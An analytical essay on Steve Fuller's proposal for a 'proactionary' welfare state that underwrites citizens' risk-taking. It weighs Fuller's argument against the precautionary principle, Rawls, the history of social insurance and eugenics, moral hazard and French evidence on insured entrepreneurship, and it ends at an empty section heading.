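# Steve Fuller's proposal that the state should underwrite citizens' risk-taking

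## What Fuller proposes and the principles behind it

Steve Fuller proposes that the welfare state encourage citizens to take risks that may benefit everyone, and stop treating protection from harm as its first task. Legislators would presume that people are allowed to try new things, and would deal with the damage afterwards. Fuller calls this a proactionary welfare state; he and his commentators also call it Welfare State 2.0.

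Steve Fuller is a philosopher and sociologist who holds the Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology (the study of how societies produce and distribute knowledge) at the University of Warwick. In a May 2012 Project Syndicate column, *The Future of Ideological Conflict*, he suggested that attitudes to risk might replace left and right as the main political divide. In November 2013 David Budtz Pedersen of Aarhus University published a comment on Fuller's "welfare state 2.0" in an online journal, the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (2013). Fuller credits that comment with prompting what he wrote next. *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (Fuller, 2014) set out the proposal in three pages. Delegates at a conference in Amsterdam that April received an abridged version in a handbook from Policy Network, a centre-left think tank under the New Labour politician Peter Mandelson.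 In July, *The Proactionary Imperative* (Fuller and Lipińska, 2014), a book written with Veronika Lipińska, who worked in Warwick's law department, gave a more detailed philosophical case.

The essay's first readers were practical politicians. Fuller offered them a default rule for legislation rather than a policy scheme, and he names no agency, budget or entitlement. Most of the argument concerns where that rule comes from.

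### Two rules for judging an innovation

Under the precautionary principle, regulators should hold back an innovation that might do serious harm until there is good reason to think it safe. The principle has no single agreed wording, and versions differ in strength. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The later Wingspread Declaration is stronger. It omits the condition that the harm be serious and the reference to cost, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

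The rival rule comes from Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance human capacities radically. More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) grew out of a 2004 meeting of his Extropy Institute. Fuller describes it as a reply to President George W. Bush's bioethics council, which had urged scientists to lower their ambitions for enhancing human beings. More begins from the claim that "People's freedom to innovate technologically is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity." Under his principle, anyone deciding whether to develop, deploy or restrict a technology must weigh risks and opportunities by an open, scientific procedure, count "the costs of restrictions and lost opportunities as fully as direct effects", and prefer measures that are proportionate to the likelihood and size of the effects.

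More breaks this into ten principles, two of which matter most here. The first, freedom to innovate, places the burden of proof on "those who propose restrictive measures." Under the second, proportionality, a regulator may consider a restriction only if the possible impact is fairly likely and severe. If the activity also brings benefits, the regulator must discount the harm by how easily people could adapt to it.

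Suppose a seed company wants to sell a genetically modified maize that kills a caterpillar pest. One laboratory study suggests that its pollen may also poison a butterfly species, but nobody knows how much pollen the butterflies encounter in real fields. Under the Wingspread wording, the regulator keeps the maize off the market until the company produces evidence that it is safe. Under the Rio wording, the regulator must first ask whether losing the butterfly would be serious or irreversible, and whether a ban is a cost-effective way to prevent it, since a planting limit near butterfly habitat might be enough. Under More's principle, farmers may plant the maize unless an objector shows that the poisoning is likely and severe. The regulator must also count the harvests lost without the maize and the insecticide farmers would keep spraying. Any restriction must be no stricter than the harm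 warrants, and the regulator must set a date to review it.

Fuller cites the controversy over genetically modified organisms as a case of precaution slowing innovation. Max More goes further and predicts disaster for countries that need such crops to feed their people.

Fuller turns More's principle from instructions for decision-makers into something closer to a picture of the species, with humanity as "a seasoned gambler" who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably" and learns from each loss. However, a loss that humanity can survive may still ruin the person who bears it. Fuller is also bolder than More about permanent damage. More tells decision-makers to give irreversible impacts priority over temporary ones, while Fuller says that where precautionaries see irreversible loss, proactionaries think about compensation. Compensation works for a farmer whose field the maize has contaminated,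 but it is hard to see who would receive it for harm to the butterfly.

### Which principle governs

Fuller does not want to abolish precaution. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, an interview with an American environmental think tank, he gives an ordering. The proactionary principle governs innovation as a whole, precaution remains as a side constraint, and whoever wants precaution in a particular case carries the burden of proof. (Moral philosophers often use "side constraint" for a limit that nobody may cross whatever the gain. Fuller's version is much weaker, because it binds only once somebody has made the case for it.)

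Fuller's reason is that policy needs to turn uncertainty into manageable risk, and that laboratory experiments, computer simulations and clinical trials can't replace what people learn by intervening directly in the world. He has a point in the maize case, because nobody can find out how much pollen reaches the butterflies without planting some maize. But the argument supports a small, closely monitored planting at least as well as general release.

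Fuller says that EU legislation relates the two principles in "roughly the exact opposite" way. The qualifier "roughly" matters, because the EU limits its use of precaution. Holbrook and Briggle's *Knowledge kills action* describes how the European Commission set out those limits in 2000. The decision to invoke precaution is political, but officials may do so only when someone has identified a possible harm and scientists remain uncertain how probable it is. They must then respect proportionality, consistency and cost-benefit analysis, and keep monitoring the science. Fuller concedes that the EU has not adopted the precautionary principle categorically and that the results have not always been bad. David and Meredith's *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative* notes that defenders of EU research funding point to its current emphasis on removing barriers to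 innovation, which fits poorly with the book's picture of science as heavily restricted. Fuller and the EU seem to differ mainly on where to start when evidence is missing.

So far the argument covers only crops, chemicals and drugs, and Fuller needs a further step to extend it to pensions and sick pay. Scalambrino (2014), in *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, a review of the book, quotes the passage that makes this step. Fuller and Lipińska give two reasons why the European Commission favours precaution: the principle's standing in international environmental law, and its fit with the usual idea that a welfare state should protect people rather than promote them. They argue that together these lead officials to worry about who will be harmed before they ask who will benefit. On this view, precaution in regulation and protection in welfare reflect the same habit of mind, which Fuller blames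 partly on the philosopher John Rawls, and reversing it should correct both. He therefore demands that the proactionary principle become the default for "any future welfare state legislation", not only for laws on technology.

### Who gets to take the risks

A libertarian could agree with nearly everything up to this point. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (Thomas, 2025) distinguishes the libertarian strand of transhumanism that More inspired from a social-democratic one that James Hughes helped develop. More's text is mainly about limiting what governments may forbid. When an innovation injures someone, he looks to the common law, under which courts hold people liable in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He proposes no public fund and does not ask who can afford to innovate.

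Fuller wants the state to "democratise – and thereby demystify — the entrepreneurial attitude". At present, he writes, only self-described entrepreneurs have a licence to be openly proactionary, and only in order to create wealth. He wonders in passing whether they are so comfortable with upheaval because they were already wealthy. His point is a strong one, because someone with savings can lose a year's income on a failed idea and try again, while a tenant with two children and no savings can't. A government that only lifts restrictions therefore helps only the person with savings. David and Meredith see the same break with the transhumanist movement. They write that most transhumanists think free markets have already made political distribution redundant, and that Fuller and Lipińska reject this in favour of an equal right to enhance oneself.

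Fuller is much less clear about how the state would spread this attitude. He draws three lessons from Western intellectual history that he wants the next generation to learn. The first is that successful innovations benefit other people more than the innovator, so the living owe a debt to the risky and sometimes violent experiments of their ancestors, and should run comparable risks with better monitoring and compensation. The second is that values adapt. Opponents of the motor car were right that it would dirty the air and cut people off from nature, but later generations came to value speed and convenience more than anything a horse could offer. This example proves less than Fuller needs, because a generation that had grown up with horses and clean air would probably have approved of those too. The third lesson is that there is more to the value of a life than living it, so even one's own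 survival becomes negotiable. On this account, progress is a matter of "how freely and knowledgeably people accept greater levels of risk".

Lessons alone won't help the tenant. She needs someone to share the loss, which is what insurance ordinarily does. If 1,000 households each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a fire that would cost £50,000, each household's expected loss is £500 a year. Premiums of £500 each would raise £500,000, enough to pay for the ten fires in a typical year, and households would pay a little more to cover administration and bad years. Each household accepts a small, certain cost in return for protection against an unlikely but ruinous one. To underwrite a venture is to promise in advance to bear some or all of the loss if it fails. If the state promised to cover 80 per cent of a nurse's losses while she developed a new wound dressing, and she lost £20,000, she would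 pay £4,000. Unlike a house fire, though, this is a risk she chose, and there are no records of similar dressings to use in estimating the odds. Whoever backs her also needs some ventures to succeed, or taxpayers willing to pay when they don't.

Fuller's statements differ on whether the state should protect people from the consequences of the risks they take. Holbrook and Briggle, summarising his earlier writing, describe a welfare state that would both reward risk-taking and protect citizens from its bad consequences. On their reading, public control of risk would also shield people from corporations that care mainly about profit. In the 2014 essay, though, Fuller writes that proactionaries would not shield people from "the worst consequences of their actions", and would instead give them recognition for making the most of what they had. Only the earlier version sounds like underwriting.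 Perhaps he means that the state should cover some losses but not the worst. That would be odd, because the worst losses are the ones that keep people without savings from taking risks at all.

### Do the two principles really differ?

J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle, then at Georgia Tech and the University of North Texas, doubt that choosing between precaution and proaction makes much difference. They place the two principles on a single spectrum and consider its extremes caricatures, since no proactionary wants companies to release chemicals about which nobody knows anything and no precautionary wants to shut down all industry. They argue that More makes the contrast sharp by describing precaution in its most extreme form. His own proportionality clause leaves regulators plenty of room to restrict things, since somebody still has to judge what counts as likely and severe. A precautionary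 regulator and a proactionary one could therefore study the maize and write the same rule. The remaining difference is one of degree, over how much to find out before acting.

Holbrook and Briggle also argue, more cynically, that people can use either principle to justify a decision they have already made on other grounds. In the dispute over hydraulic fracturing, an environmentalist's worst outcome is pollution and a venture capitalist's is a poor return, so both could call themselves precautionary while wanting opposite policies. In *Knowing and acting* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, they had already observed that people's views on how much knowledge to require tend to follow their interests. The drilling companies, for example, profit without bearing the full cost of contamination.

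Fuller's rule about the burden of proof is a partial answer. A burden of proof determines the decision when the evidence is inconclusive. If the evidence on the maize is strong in either direction, both regulators reach the same verdict, and Holbrook and Briggle are right, but if it is weak, the precautionary regulator forbids the maize and Fuller's regulator permits it. Let *p* be the probability, on present evidence, that the maize does unacceptable harm. Suppose the precautionary regulator permits it only when *p* is below 5 per cent, and Fuller's regulator forbids it only when *p* is above 60 per cent. They then disagree whenever *p* is from 5 to 60 per cent. New technologies will often start in that range because nobody has yet done the studies, and these are the cases that interest Fuller most. He has in mind research that combines nanotechnology, biology, neuroscience and computing,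 which he thinks can be adequately tested only in the real world.

Those percentages, however, are invented. Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof (who has to show something) from the standard of proof (how convincingly they have to show it). Fuller assigns the burden, but he does not set the standard in either the essay or the interview. If his 60 per cent were lowered to 10, his regulator would behave much like a European one. So the rule does separate the two principles, but nobody can say by how much until Fuller supplies a number or an equivalent.

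Holbrook and Briggle prefer to debate what they call the burden of risk, which covers who pays for the studies, whether the studies must come before the activity, how many are enough, and who answers for the harm. They want supporters and opponents of an activity to settle these questions together, case by case. Their approach addresses a problem that Fuller's rule overlooks. If objectors must prove harm, a seed company with extensive laboratory data can do nothing while a conservation charity raises money for a field trial. Fuller does ask for better monitoring and publicity, and he could fix this problem by requiring innovators to collect and publish results, but that requirement would return part of the burden to them.

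The rule is even harder to apply to welfare, because it requires deciding which side is proposing the innovation. This is obvious with a crop, but not if a minister wants to cut sick pay and spend the money on grants for people with risky ideas. If Fuller's default is read literally, defenders of sick pay would have to prove that the cut will do harm, and the government could try it on sick people in the meantime. He may not intend anything so extreme. Holbrook and Briggle suspect that his outrageous tone is deliberate, and quote his remark that overstatement "invites participation from others".

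## The sources in social insurance and human-capital thinking

Fuller blames the welfare state's reputation on its defenders, above all John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what people would want if they did not know their place in society. Fuller says Rawls assumed they would want their own fate not to be too bad, even if this limited how well they and others might do. Uncertainty then becomes a matter of "fear rather than hope", and both friends and enemies of the welfare state see it as a safety net. *The Proactionary Principle* adds that officials can then start to treat reducing risk as an end in itself. Fuller contrasts this with an older tradition in which he thinks governments invested in their citizens and experimented.

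### Rawls and the fear of losing

Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, talents or chances of ending up poor. He argued that they would first secure equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, then adopt the difference principle, under which inequalities of income and wealth are just only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. PoliSciData's *Beyond Rawls* gives the common reading that they choose this way because they are risk-averse. Rawls denied that he needed to assume any special dislike of risk. He pointed instead to the stakes, since people behind the veil choose once, for their whole lives, without knowing the odds. Fuller's seasoned gambler, by contrast, can recover from a loss and bet again.

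Suppose that three societies offer the same liberties and opportunities, and that each consists of three equal groups. In society A everyone earns £20,000. In B the groups earn £25,000, £40,000 and £400,000, and in C they earn £22,000, £80,000 and £900,000. Rawls prefers B to A because the poorest are £5,000 better off, even though the richest in B earn sixteen times as much as the poorest. He also prefers B to C. Fuller has a case against this second preference, because two-thirds of the population give up large gains so that the poorest third can have another £3,000 each. Rawls therefore doesn't limit how much the richest can earn, but he rules out gains that leave the worst-off group poorer than it could have been. He would accept the kind of innovation Fuller celebrates, which eventually makes everyone richer.

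The economist John Harsanyi made a more precise version of the complaint. He thought a rational person behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and pick the society with the highest average welfare, which here would probably be C. But even Harsanyi's chooser would want a good deal of insurance, because an extra £1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If her welfare rises with the square root of her income, an even chance of £10,000 or £90,000 is worth (100 + 300) / 2 = 200 units to her, the same as a guaranteed £40,000. She would therefore take a guaranteed £45,000 over this gamble, even though it pays £50,000 on average. A Rawlsian can also defend insurance without appealing to fear. *Fair Terms of Social Cooperation among Equals* (Otsuka 2023) defends collective pensions as a reciprocal agreement among equals, who pool their risks because each of them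 gains from it.

Rawls is also an awkward target because he later rejected the capitalist welfare state, on the grounds that it lets a small group own most of the productive wealth and then pays relief to everyone who loses out. He preferred a property-owning democracy, in which the state spreads capital and education widely from the start. The Practical Philosophy Group's *Property-owning democracy* calls this the most prominent alternative to the capitalist welfare state. People who own some capital can more easily recover from failure, so Rawls's favoured system might do quite a lot to democratise the entrepreneurial attitude.

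### The welfare state before Rawls

The main welfare states were already decades old when Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, so he can at most have changed how people defended them. Fuller gives a different explanation in his interview with the Breakthrough Institute. He says that the welfare state turned towards stabilising the fortunes of the poor as the Cold War went on, and that by the 1980s its defenders cared about little except income inequality.

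Fuller's *Social Democracy and Neoliberalism* (2019) gives his fullest account of the proposal's forerunners. (The PDF is dated February 2018, but it discusses a debate from July 2018, and the website of the journal, Global Policy, gives the date as 4 February 2019.) It begins with Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor who introduced the first national social insurance in the 1880s. Fuller describes a bargain of "welfare for warfare": the rich accepted higher taxes because they feared that the poor would otherwise refuse to defend rich people's wealth in a war, and the poor received social security in return for their loyalty. *Prolegomena to any future transhumanist politics* adds that Bismarck was responding to Marx's prediction of a workers' revolution, and that most workers accepted his offer of something modest but certain instead of a risky utopia.

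Some of Fuller's account needs correcting. Contributions from workers and employers paid for most of Bismarck's insurance, with a state subsidy for pensions, so it was much less of a tax on the rich than Fuller suggests. German men also owed military service before any of these laws passed. The rivalry with the socialists is a more convincing motive, but it weakens Fuller's larger argument. If Bismarck succeeded because most people prefer certainty to risk, then the first welfare state was offering security to people who did not want to take risks almost ninety years before Rawls.

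The French philosopher François Ewald's history of the welfare state, *L'État providence* (1986), suits Fuller better. It gives a central place to France's 1898 law on industrial accidents, under which injured workers no longer had to prove that their employer was at fault. They received a fixed sum, and in most cases gave up the right to sue for more. Legislators had accepted that industry would injure a fairly predictable number of people every year, and they chose to compensate the injured and let the factories carry on. That choice is close to Fuller's preference for compensation. However, Ewald later treated precaution as a break with insurance, because it deals with harms that nobody can calculate or repair with money. If he is right, Fuller and Lipińska are wrong to suppose that the welfare state and the precautionary principle come from the same way of thinking, and a government could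 abandon precaution without changing sick pay.

Fuller gives most of the credit in Britain to the Fabians, a society of socialists who wanted gradual reform under expert administration. He admires their enthusiasm for data and their readiness to reorganize families, classes and trade unions if another arrangement might work better. He calls William Beveridge's plan for the British welfare state "Fabian-inspired" and says it aimed to make people "fit to be free".

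Beveridge's 1942 report, *Social Insurance and Allied Services*, partly supports this. Under its plan, everyone would pay a flat contribution and receive a flat, subsistence-level benefit when sick, unemployed or retired. Beveridge wanted the state to leave people room and reason to provide more than this minimum for themselves. But he was a Liberal. Jones (2013) counts him and John Maynard Keynes as the Liberal Party's most influential policy intellectuals by 1945, and says that they favoured a larger state because they expected its activities to be productive. The leading Fabians, Sidney and Beatrice Webb, had unsuccessfully opposed the compulsory insurance of 1911, which Beveridge helped to design. Beatrice Webb wanted something more like an investment, and complained that the state would pay out without getting better conduct in return.

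In the Breakthrough interview, Fuller describes three periods of American reform. The Progressives of the early twentieth century brought in antitrust laws and a national income tax. In the New Deal of the 1930s, Franklin Roosevelt's government took on the regulation of finance and labour relations. In Lyndon Johnson's Great Society of the 1960s, Fuller says, the government openly experimented on the population. His example is busing, in which officials sent children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to mix races and classes. He also recommends the work of the psychologist Donald Campbell, who developed ways to judge a policy's effects without assigning people to it at random. Fuller suggests that the last chapter of his book with Lipińska could be a fourth stage.

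Fuller does not mention the Social Security Act of 1935, which created federal old-age pensions and unemployment insurance and is the New Deal's most obvious contribution to the welfare state. Busing is also an odd example, since judges ordered much of it after Johnson had left office. A better one is the experiment that Johnson's anti-poverty office began in New Jersey in 1968, in which researchers randomly assigned poor families to different levels of guaranteed income and recorded whether they worked less. The government ran the experiment to find out how much security it could afford to give people. A state can experiment in this way without asking its citizens to take risks, and the children who were bused had not chosen to take any.

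### Public spending as a risky investment

Fuller credits the term "human capital" to the Progressive-era economist Irving Fisher. It means a person's health, skills and abilities, seen as an asset in which that person or the state can invest. Fuller uses the idea to explain why neoliberals, who he says want the state to create and maintain markets, can support universal education and health care. The state invests in everybody without knowing "who will need or make the most out of the investment", in the hope that enough people will lead more productive lives.

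Fuller attributes this view to neoliberals, and although he is clearly sympathetic to it, he does not adopt all of it. He himself argues that neoliberals and social democrats share a Fabian ancestry and should reconcile. In *A response to Steve Fuller*, Söderberg (2018) objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that the two groups look alike only to someone who already sees the world as a neoliberal does.

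Fuller's discussion of universities shows the difference. Social democrats ask everyone to help pay for training doctors because everyone gets better medical care. Neoliberals suspect the patient who never went to university of free riding, because she enjoys the benefits without having invested in herself. Fuller cites Lord Browne's 2010 review of student finance as an example of the neoliberal approach, and concedes that it now looks too optimistic about the returns. English student loans are nevertheless close to underwriting. Graduates repay a share of what they earn above a threshold, and the state eventually writes off any remaining debt, so it bears much of the loss when a degree does not pay.

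Universal Credit, the British payment for people who are out of work or on low incomes, fits less well. The Conservative minister Iain Duncan Smith introduced it in 2013. Fuller thinks the name is crucial because "credit" suggests an investment in someone who will eventually provide for herself, whereas "benefit" would suggest charity. But recipients do not repay the money when they succeed, and the word comes from the tax credits that the previous Labour government paid to families and low earners.

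The rules are also hard on people who try something new. Once a self-employed claimant has had a year to get started, officials usually assume that she earns roughly the minimum wage for the hours they expect her to work, and they reduce her payment accordingly, even if her business has made almost nothing. If she had stayed unemployed and looked for a job, they would not have assumed that she had any earnings. Duncan Smith's scheme does push people towards supporting themselves, as Fuller says, but through a steady wage rather than a new venture.

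### The link with eugenics

Fuller is open about the worst part of this inheritance, which is eugenics, the movement to improve human populations by influencing who has children. In The Conversation's *Progressive eugenics is hardly history*, he calls the welfare state the most important idea from eugenics that people still honour. He says the original economic argument was that the state would work out scientifically who suited which social role, then supply the appropriate health care and education. He even treats the phrase "cradle to grave" as a remnant of eugenics, though the maternity and funeral grants in Beveridge's plan explain it well enough.

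Fuller and Lipińska want to keep the ambition of eugenics. They describe it as humanity's "coming of age", when people who had bred plants and animals for centuries began to take responsibility for their own biology. They share the hostility of Francis Galton, who coined the word, to laws that pass wealth and position down family lines whatever the heirs are like. *Proactionary Biology*, the chapter on eugenics in Fuller and Lipińska (2014), treats history as a record of paths not taken that people can return to. David and Meredith report that Fuller and Lipińska reject oppressive and murderous forms of eugenics. Fuller agrees that the Holocaust and forced sterilisation earned eugenics its reputation, and he notes that individuals now want to make many of the decisions that Galton's followers gave to the state.

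But when Fuller writes of the progressive eugenicists' "ill-chosen means", he is too lenient about their ends. In his own summary, the state had to decide "whether to change the person's environment or the person herself". That is an alarming power even if officials never sterilise anybody. Utopia or Dystopia's review, *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, complains that Fuller fails to reckon with abuses outside Nazi Germany and that his book relies on crude genetics, when thousands of genes may influence a trait such as intelligence.

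The historical link between eugenics and the welfare state is real but looser than Fuller makes it. PERC's *Elective Affinity* names the Webbs, Beveridge, Keynes and Winston Churchill among the British supporters of eugenics. Socialists, liberals and conservatives all shared this enthusiasm, so it can't explain much about why some of them built a welfare state. Fuller also points to Beveridge's attempt, as director of the London School of Economics, to make "social biology" the foundation of the social sciences. But Lancelot Hogben, whom Beveridge recruited as professor, was a fierce critic of eugenics.

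### Insuring people and investing in them

Rachel Friedman, in *Probable Justice*, traces social insurance from the eighteenth century onwards and argues that probability theory allowed governments to measure risks and distribute cover flexibly. *Understanding Social Insurance* likewise treats advances in probability and statistics as one of the preconditions for Britain's early schemes. Probability can mean how often something happens in a large group, or how confident somebody is about a single case. An insurer can rely largely on group frequencies, as with the house fires, but an investor has to judge whether this nurse will succeed with this wound dressing.

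In *Yes, There Are Hayekian Welfare States (At Least in Theory)*, the economist Andreas Bergh (2015) similarly argues that some forms of social insurance work even when officials know little, whereas public seed capital and other programmes for picking winners require a great deal of knowledge. Fuller's human-capital investors avoid part of this difficulty by offering schooling and health care to everyone, but they would face all of it once the state started backing individual ventures.

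Insurers and investors also spend money on different people. Suppose a hospital can afford one more operation. It could treat a 25-year-old woman, who would then earn £30,000 more over her lifetime, or a retired man, who would be free of severe pain but would earn nothing. A strict investor would pay for the woman's operation. Under social insurance, the man has a claim because the scheme covers his illness, and he may well go first if his need is greater. Eugenicists applied the investor's test to whole populations, and people who could promise no return fared worst.

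Fuller conflates social insurance with investment in human capital when he remarks that nobody knows who will "need or make the most out of" public spending. Need is a reason to insure people, whereas the prospect that they will make the most of the money is a reason to invest in them. Often both reasons apply, as when a health service vaccinates a child or gets an injured builder back to work, so he is right that welfare states have always done some investing. But the schemes of Bismarck and Beveridge mainly paid people because they were ill, injured, old or out of work. They are a good precedent for sharing losses but very little help in deciding whose risks the state should back.

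## How the state would back risk-takers

Fuller's case for backing risk-takers starts from the first of his three historical lessons, that other people gain more than the innovator when a risk pays off. In the 2014 essay, he calls this true "almost by definition". Few entrepreneurs foresee how much change they will cause, and their success gives rivals something to build on. He concludes that people should keep taking large risks, with compensation for "those violated in the process".

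The conclusion needs a premise that Fuller doesn't state, namely that people left to themselves take too few useful risks. An economist would supply it by pointing out that someone deciding whether to try a new device compares her own possible gain with her own possible loss, and mostly ignores what strangers stand to gain. With that step added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Successful innovations benefit other people more than the innovator.
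2. People mainly weigh their own gains and losses, so they refuse some risks whose total benefits exceed their total costs.
3. When such a risk goes wrong, money can make good most of the harm.
4. The state should therefore encourage these risks, monitor and publish the results, and pay for the damage.

Decent evidence supports the first premise. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948. But the premise covers only successes, and a state that backs ventures in advance also has to pay for the failures. A failure can still be useful to other people if they hear about it. In his essay *The Proactionary Principle*, Fuller discusses a plan to run risky experiments on ships outside territorial waters, and insists that all the results, good or bad, enter the public domain. Companies often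 prefer to hide their failures, but a state could make publishing the results a condition of its funding.

The third premise is weaker, because money can replace a lost harvest or a year's income but can't do much for someone who has died. Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that proactionaries could improve on the past by "getting clearer about what might count as adequate compensation", which leaves the scheme's central term undefined.

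### Who gets compensated

Suppose the nurse tries her new wound dressing on a patient, who gets an infection. The patient has a claim because somebody else's venture hurt her. The nurse has lost her savings and has nobody else to blame, so the state would cover her loss only to encourage people like her to try. It could also honour her for the attempt, which would cost very little but wouldn't help her financially.

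Fuller's phrase "those violated" includes the patient. Governments already compensate people like her when vaccines injure them. In the United States, a small tax on each dose funds compensation for people injured by certain vaccines, and they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

His remarks about the nurse are harder to reconcile. In the 2014 essay, Fuller denies her protection from the worst consequences of her actions and offers her recognition instead. But in *A Response to Michael Crow*, Fuller (2015) criticises neoliberalism for failing to provide "adequate recognition and compensation for failure", which suggests that she should get some money too. Crow, the president of Arizona State University, had asked for ideas for a new school of innovation, and Fuller proposed a research programme on "securitized risk-taking" that banks and insurance companies might fund.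 He also suggested that research ethics boards might broker joint-stock companies between researchers and their subjects.

A joint-stock company is a poor substitute for insurance, though. A patient who owned shares in the dressing would profit if it sold. If it infected her and failed, her shares would be worthless just when she needed money for treatment.

Fuller's phrase "the worst consequences" may refer to death. It comes at the end of a passage about the value of a life outlasting the body, in which he wants to reward risk-takers in ways that "keep their spirit alive". No payment can protect someone from dying, so the state may only be able to honour those who die, though it could still cover smaller losses. This reading fits the essay, but others are possible.

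In the 2014 essay, the state would act more like a driver's liability insurer, which pays the people the driver hits, than like an insurer of the risk-taker. Even this comparison is loose, and "insurer" is the wrong word, because Fuller mentions neither premiums nor an entitlement for the risk-taker. The idea that the state would also cover the nurse's own loss is an interpretation, which the 2015 letter supports better than the essay does.

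### What cover does to people's choices

Fuller gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose 1,000 volunteers could test a medical implant, and each has a 1 per cent chance of an injury costing £500,000 in care and lost earnings. The total expected cost is £5 million. The volunteers would gain £2,000 each, or £2 million in total, and other people would gain £18 million.

Without cover, each volunteer would gain £2,000 but has an expected loss of £5,000, so she declines. If the state promises to pay for every injury, she has £2,000 to gain and nothing to lose, so she accepts. Society gains £15 million after counting the injuries, and the state could recover its £5 million from the people who gained £18 million.

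Now suppose that another implant carries the same risks and offers the volunteers the same £2,000 each, but brings other people only £2 million.

| | Useful implant | Poor implant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gains to volunteers | £2m | £2m |
| Gains to others | £18m | £2m |
| Expected cost of injuries | £5m | £5m |
| Net result for society | +£15m | −£1m |
| Do volunteers accept without cover? | No | No |
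| Do volunteers accept with full cover? | Yes | Yes |

The volunteers accept the poor implant as readily as the useful one, because they stand to gain and lose the same amount from either, and society loses £1 million. This is moral hazard, in which people take worse risks when someone else bears the loss. Making the cover less generous won't solve the problem here, since any terms that persuade self-interested volunteers to test the useful implant will also persuade them to test the poor one. Somebody else has to estimate the gains to others and reject the poor implant.

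Moral hazard also affects how careful people are once they have joined. Suppose that check-ups would halve the risk of injury but cost each volunteer £500 in lost wages. Without cover, a volunteer already in the trial would attend, because the check-ups would reduce her expected loss by £2,500. With full cover, she would skip them and keep the £500. Insurers usually deal with this by making the customer bear part of the loss. If the state covered 70 per cent, an injured volunteer would have to find £150,000, and the check-ups would reduce her own expected loss by £750, which is still more than the lost wages. But a bill of £150,000 would ruin the tenant with no savings, whom Fuller wants to bring into risk-taking. The state would do better to make the check-ups a condition of full cover, which would also suit his demand for monitoring.

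Choosing the ventures is harder. Fuller's review boards might do it, but a board that brokers deals has some reason to approve them. His remarks to the Breakthrough Institute about very large engineering projects are also worrying. He observes that promoters overestimate the benefits of these projects, which compensates for underestimating the costs, and that some projects might never have been finished if everyone had estimated correctly. If a board tolerated this habit, the makers of the poor implant could get it approved by claiming that it was worth £18 million to other people.

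The state could avoid choosing by letting volunteers bear their own losses and paying them for the benefits they bring to others. They would expect to gain £15 million from testing the useful implant and to lose £1 million from testing the poor one, so they would choose correctly if they knew the figures. But the benefits may take decades to appear, and an injured volunteer would need money immediately.

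### Evidence from French founders

A French reform is a fairly good test of whether people start more businesses when the state covers part of the loss. Before the reform, unemployed people who started a business gave up their unemployment benefits, even if the business failed. The new rules took effect in July 2001, but officials publicised them only in 2002. Under these rules, people who started a business could reclaim their remaining benefits for up to three years. They could also draw benefits while the business was earning little, minus one euro for each euro they earned.

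Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* that this design rewards only people who are unsure how they will do. Someone certain to earn more than her benefits gets nothing extra, and someone certain to earn less is no better off than if she had stayed unemployed. This also makes the scheme hard to abuse, unless people hide their earnings.

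*Does Unemployment Insurance Change the Selection into Entrepreneurship?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2017) reports that the number of new firms in France rose by about 25 per cent between 2003 and 2005. Other changes in the economy could have affected this national total, so the 2020 study compared 290 industries. Unemployed founders tend to set up as sole proprietors, so the reform should have mattered most in industries where sole proprietors were already common among new firms, such as taxi driving and personal services. In the quarter of industries where sole proprietors were most common, the creation of new firms rose by 14 percentage points more than in the quarter where they were least common, which included property development and film production.

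Hombert and colleagues found no significant change in how often new firms failed, hired or grew, or in how educated their founders were. This supports Fuller's proposal, because it suggests that fear of loss had been deterring capable people as well as incapable ones. The same article cites Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016), who found that more women became self-employed after a reform gave new mothers a year in which they could return to their old jobs, and that these women's firms were no less likely to create jobs.

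French employment rose only slightly, however, because small existing firms in the exposed industries cut employment by 2.6 percentage points, which cancelled out most of the jobs at the new firms. The economy still benefited somewhat, because the new firms produced about €7,000 more per worker each year than the shrinking ones. It isn't clear whether Fuller would count a plumber who loses customers to a subsidised newcomer among "those violated". If the state compensated everyone who lost out to a competitor, innovation would become extremely expensive, so he needs to distinguish injury from ordinary competition.

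These studies support the general premise that people take more risks when the state covers some of the loss, but they don't test Fuller's scheme. Most of the French founders were starting ordinary small businesses, and only about a fifth of new firms before the reform started with any employees. The state risked little more than the benefits these people could have claimed anyway, and nobody had to judge whether a business was likely to benefit humanity.

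### Sharing the gains

The useful implant leaves £15 million to share out, and Fuller says little about who should get it. In the comment *Who Should Govern the Welfare State 2.0?* (2013), Pedersen reads him as proposing that the state spread the gains from risky experiments through taxation and compensation. On this reading, the state would tax the people who gained from the implant and use some of the money to pay those it injured.

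Pedersen asks why the winners would agree to this. He imagines a future in which some people have enhanced their bodies ("Humans 2.0") while others can't afford to ("Humans 1.0"), so citizens no longer have a common biological condition. Ordinary health insurance depends partly on healthy people knowing that they might fall ill too. Someone whose enhancements had made her immune to most diseases would have much less reason to contribute. Fuller can reply that she owes her good health to risks other people took, but this may not persuade her if she doesn't feel grateful.

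Deciding who would govern the scheme partly means deciding what its governors should aim for. Pedersen names biolibertarianism, bioegalitarianism and bioutilitarianism as three political positions for such a society. On the usual meaning of those labels, a libertarian government would let the people who gained from the implant keep most of their money, an egalitarian one would spend it on those without access to enhancement, and a utilitarian one would spend it wherever it did the most good. All three could endorse the useful implant, so agreeing to take the risk would still leave open how much to tax the gains and how to spend the revenue.

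### Owning genes together

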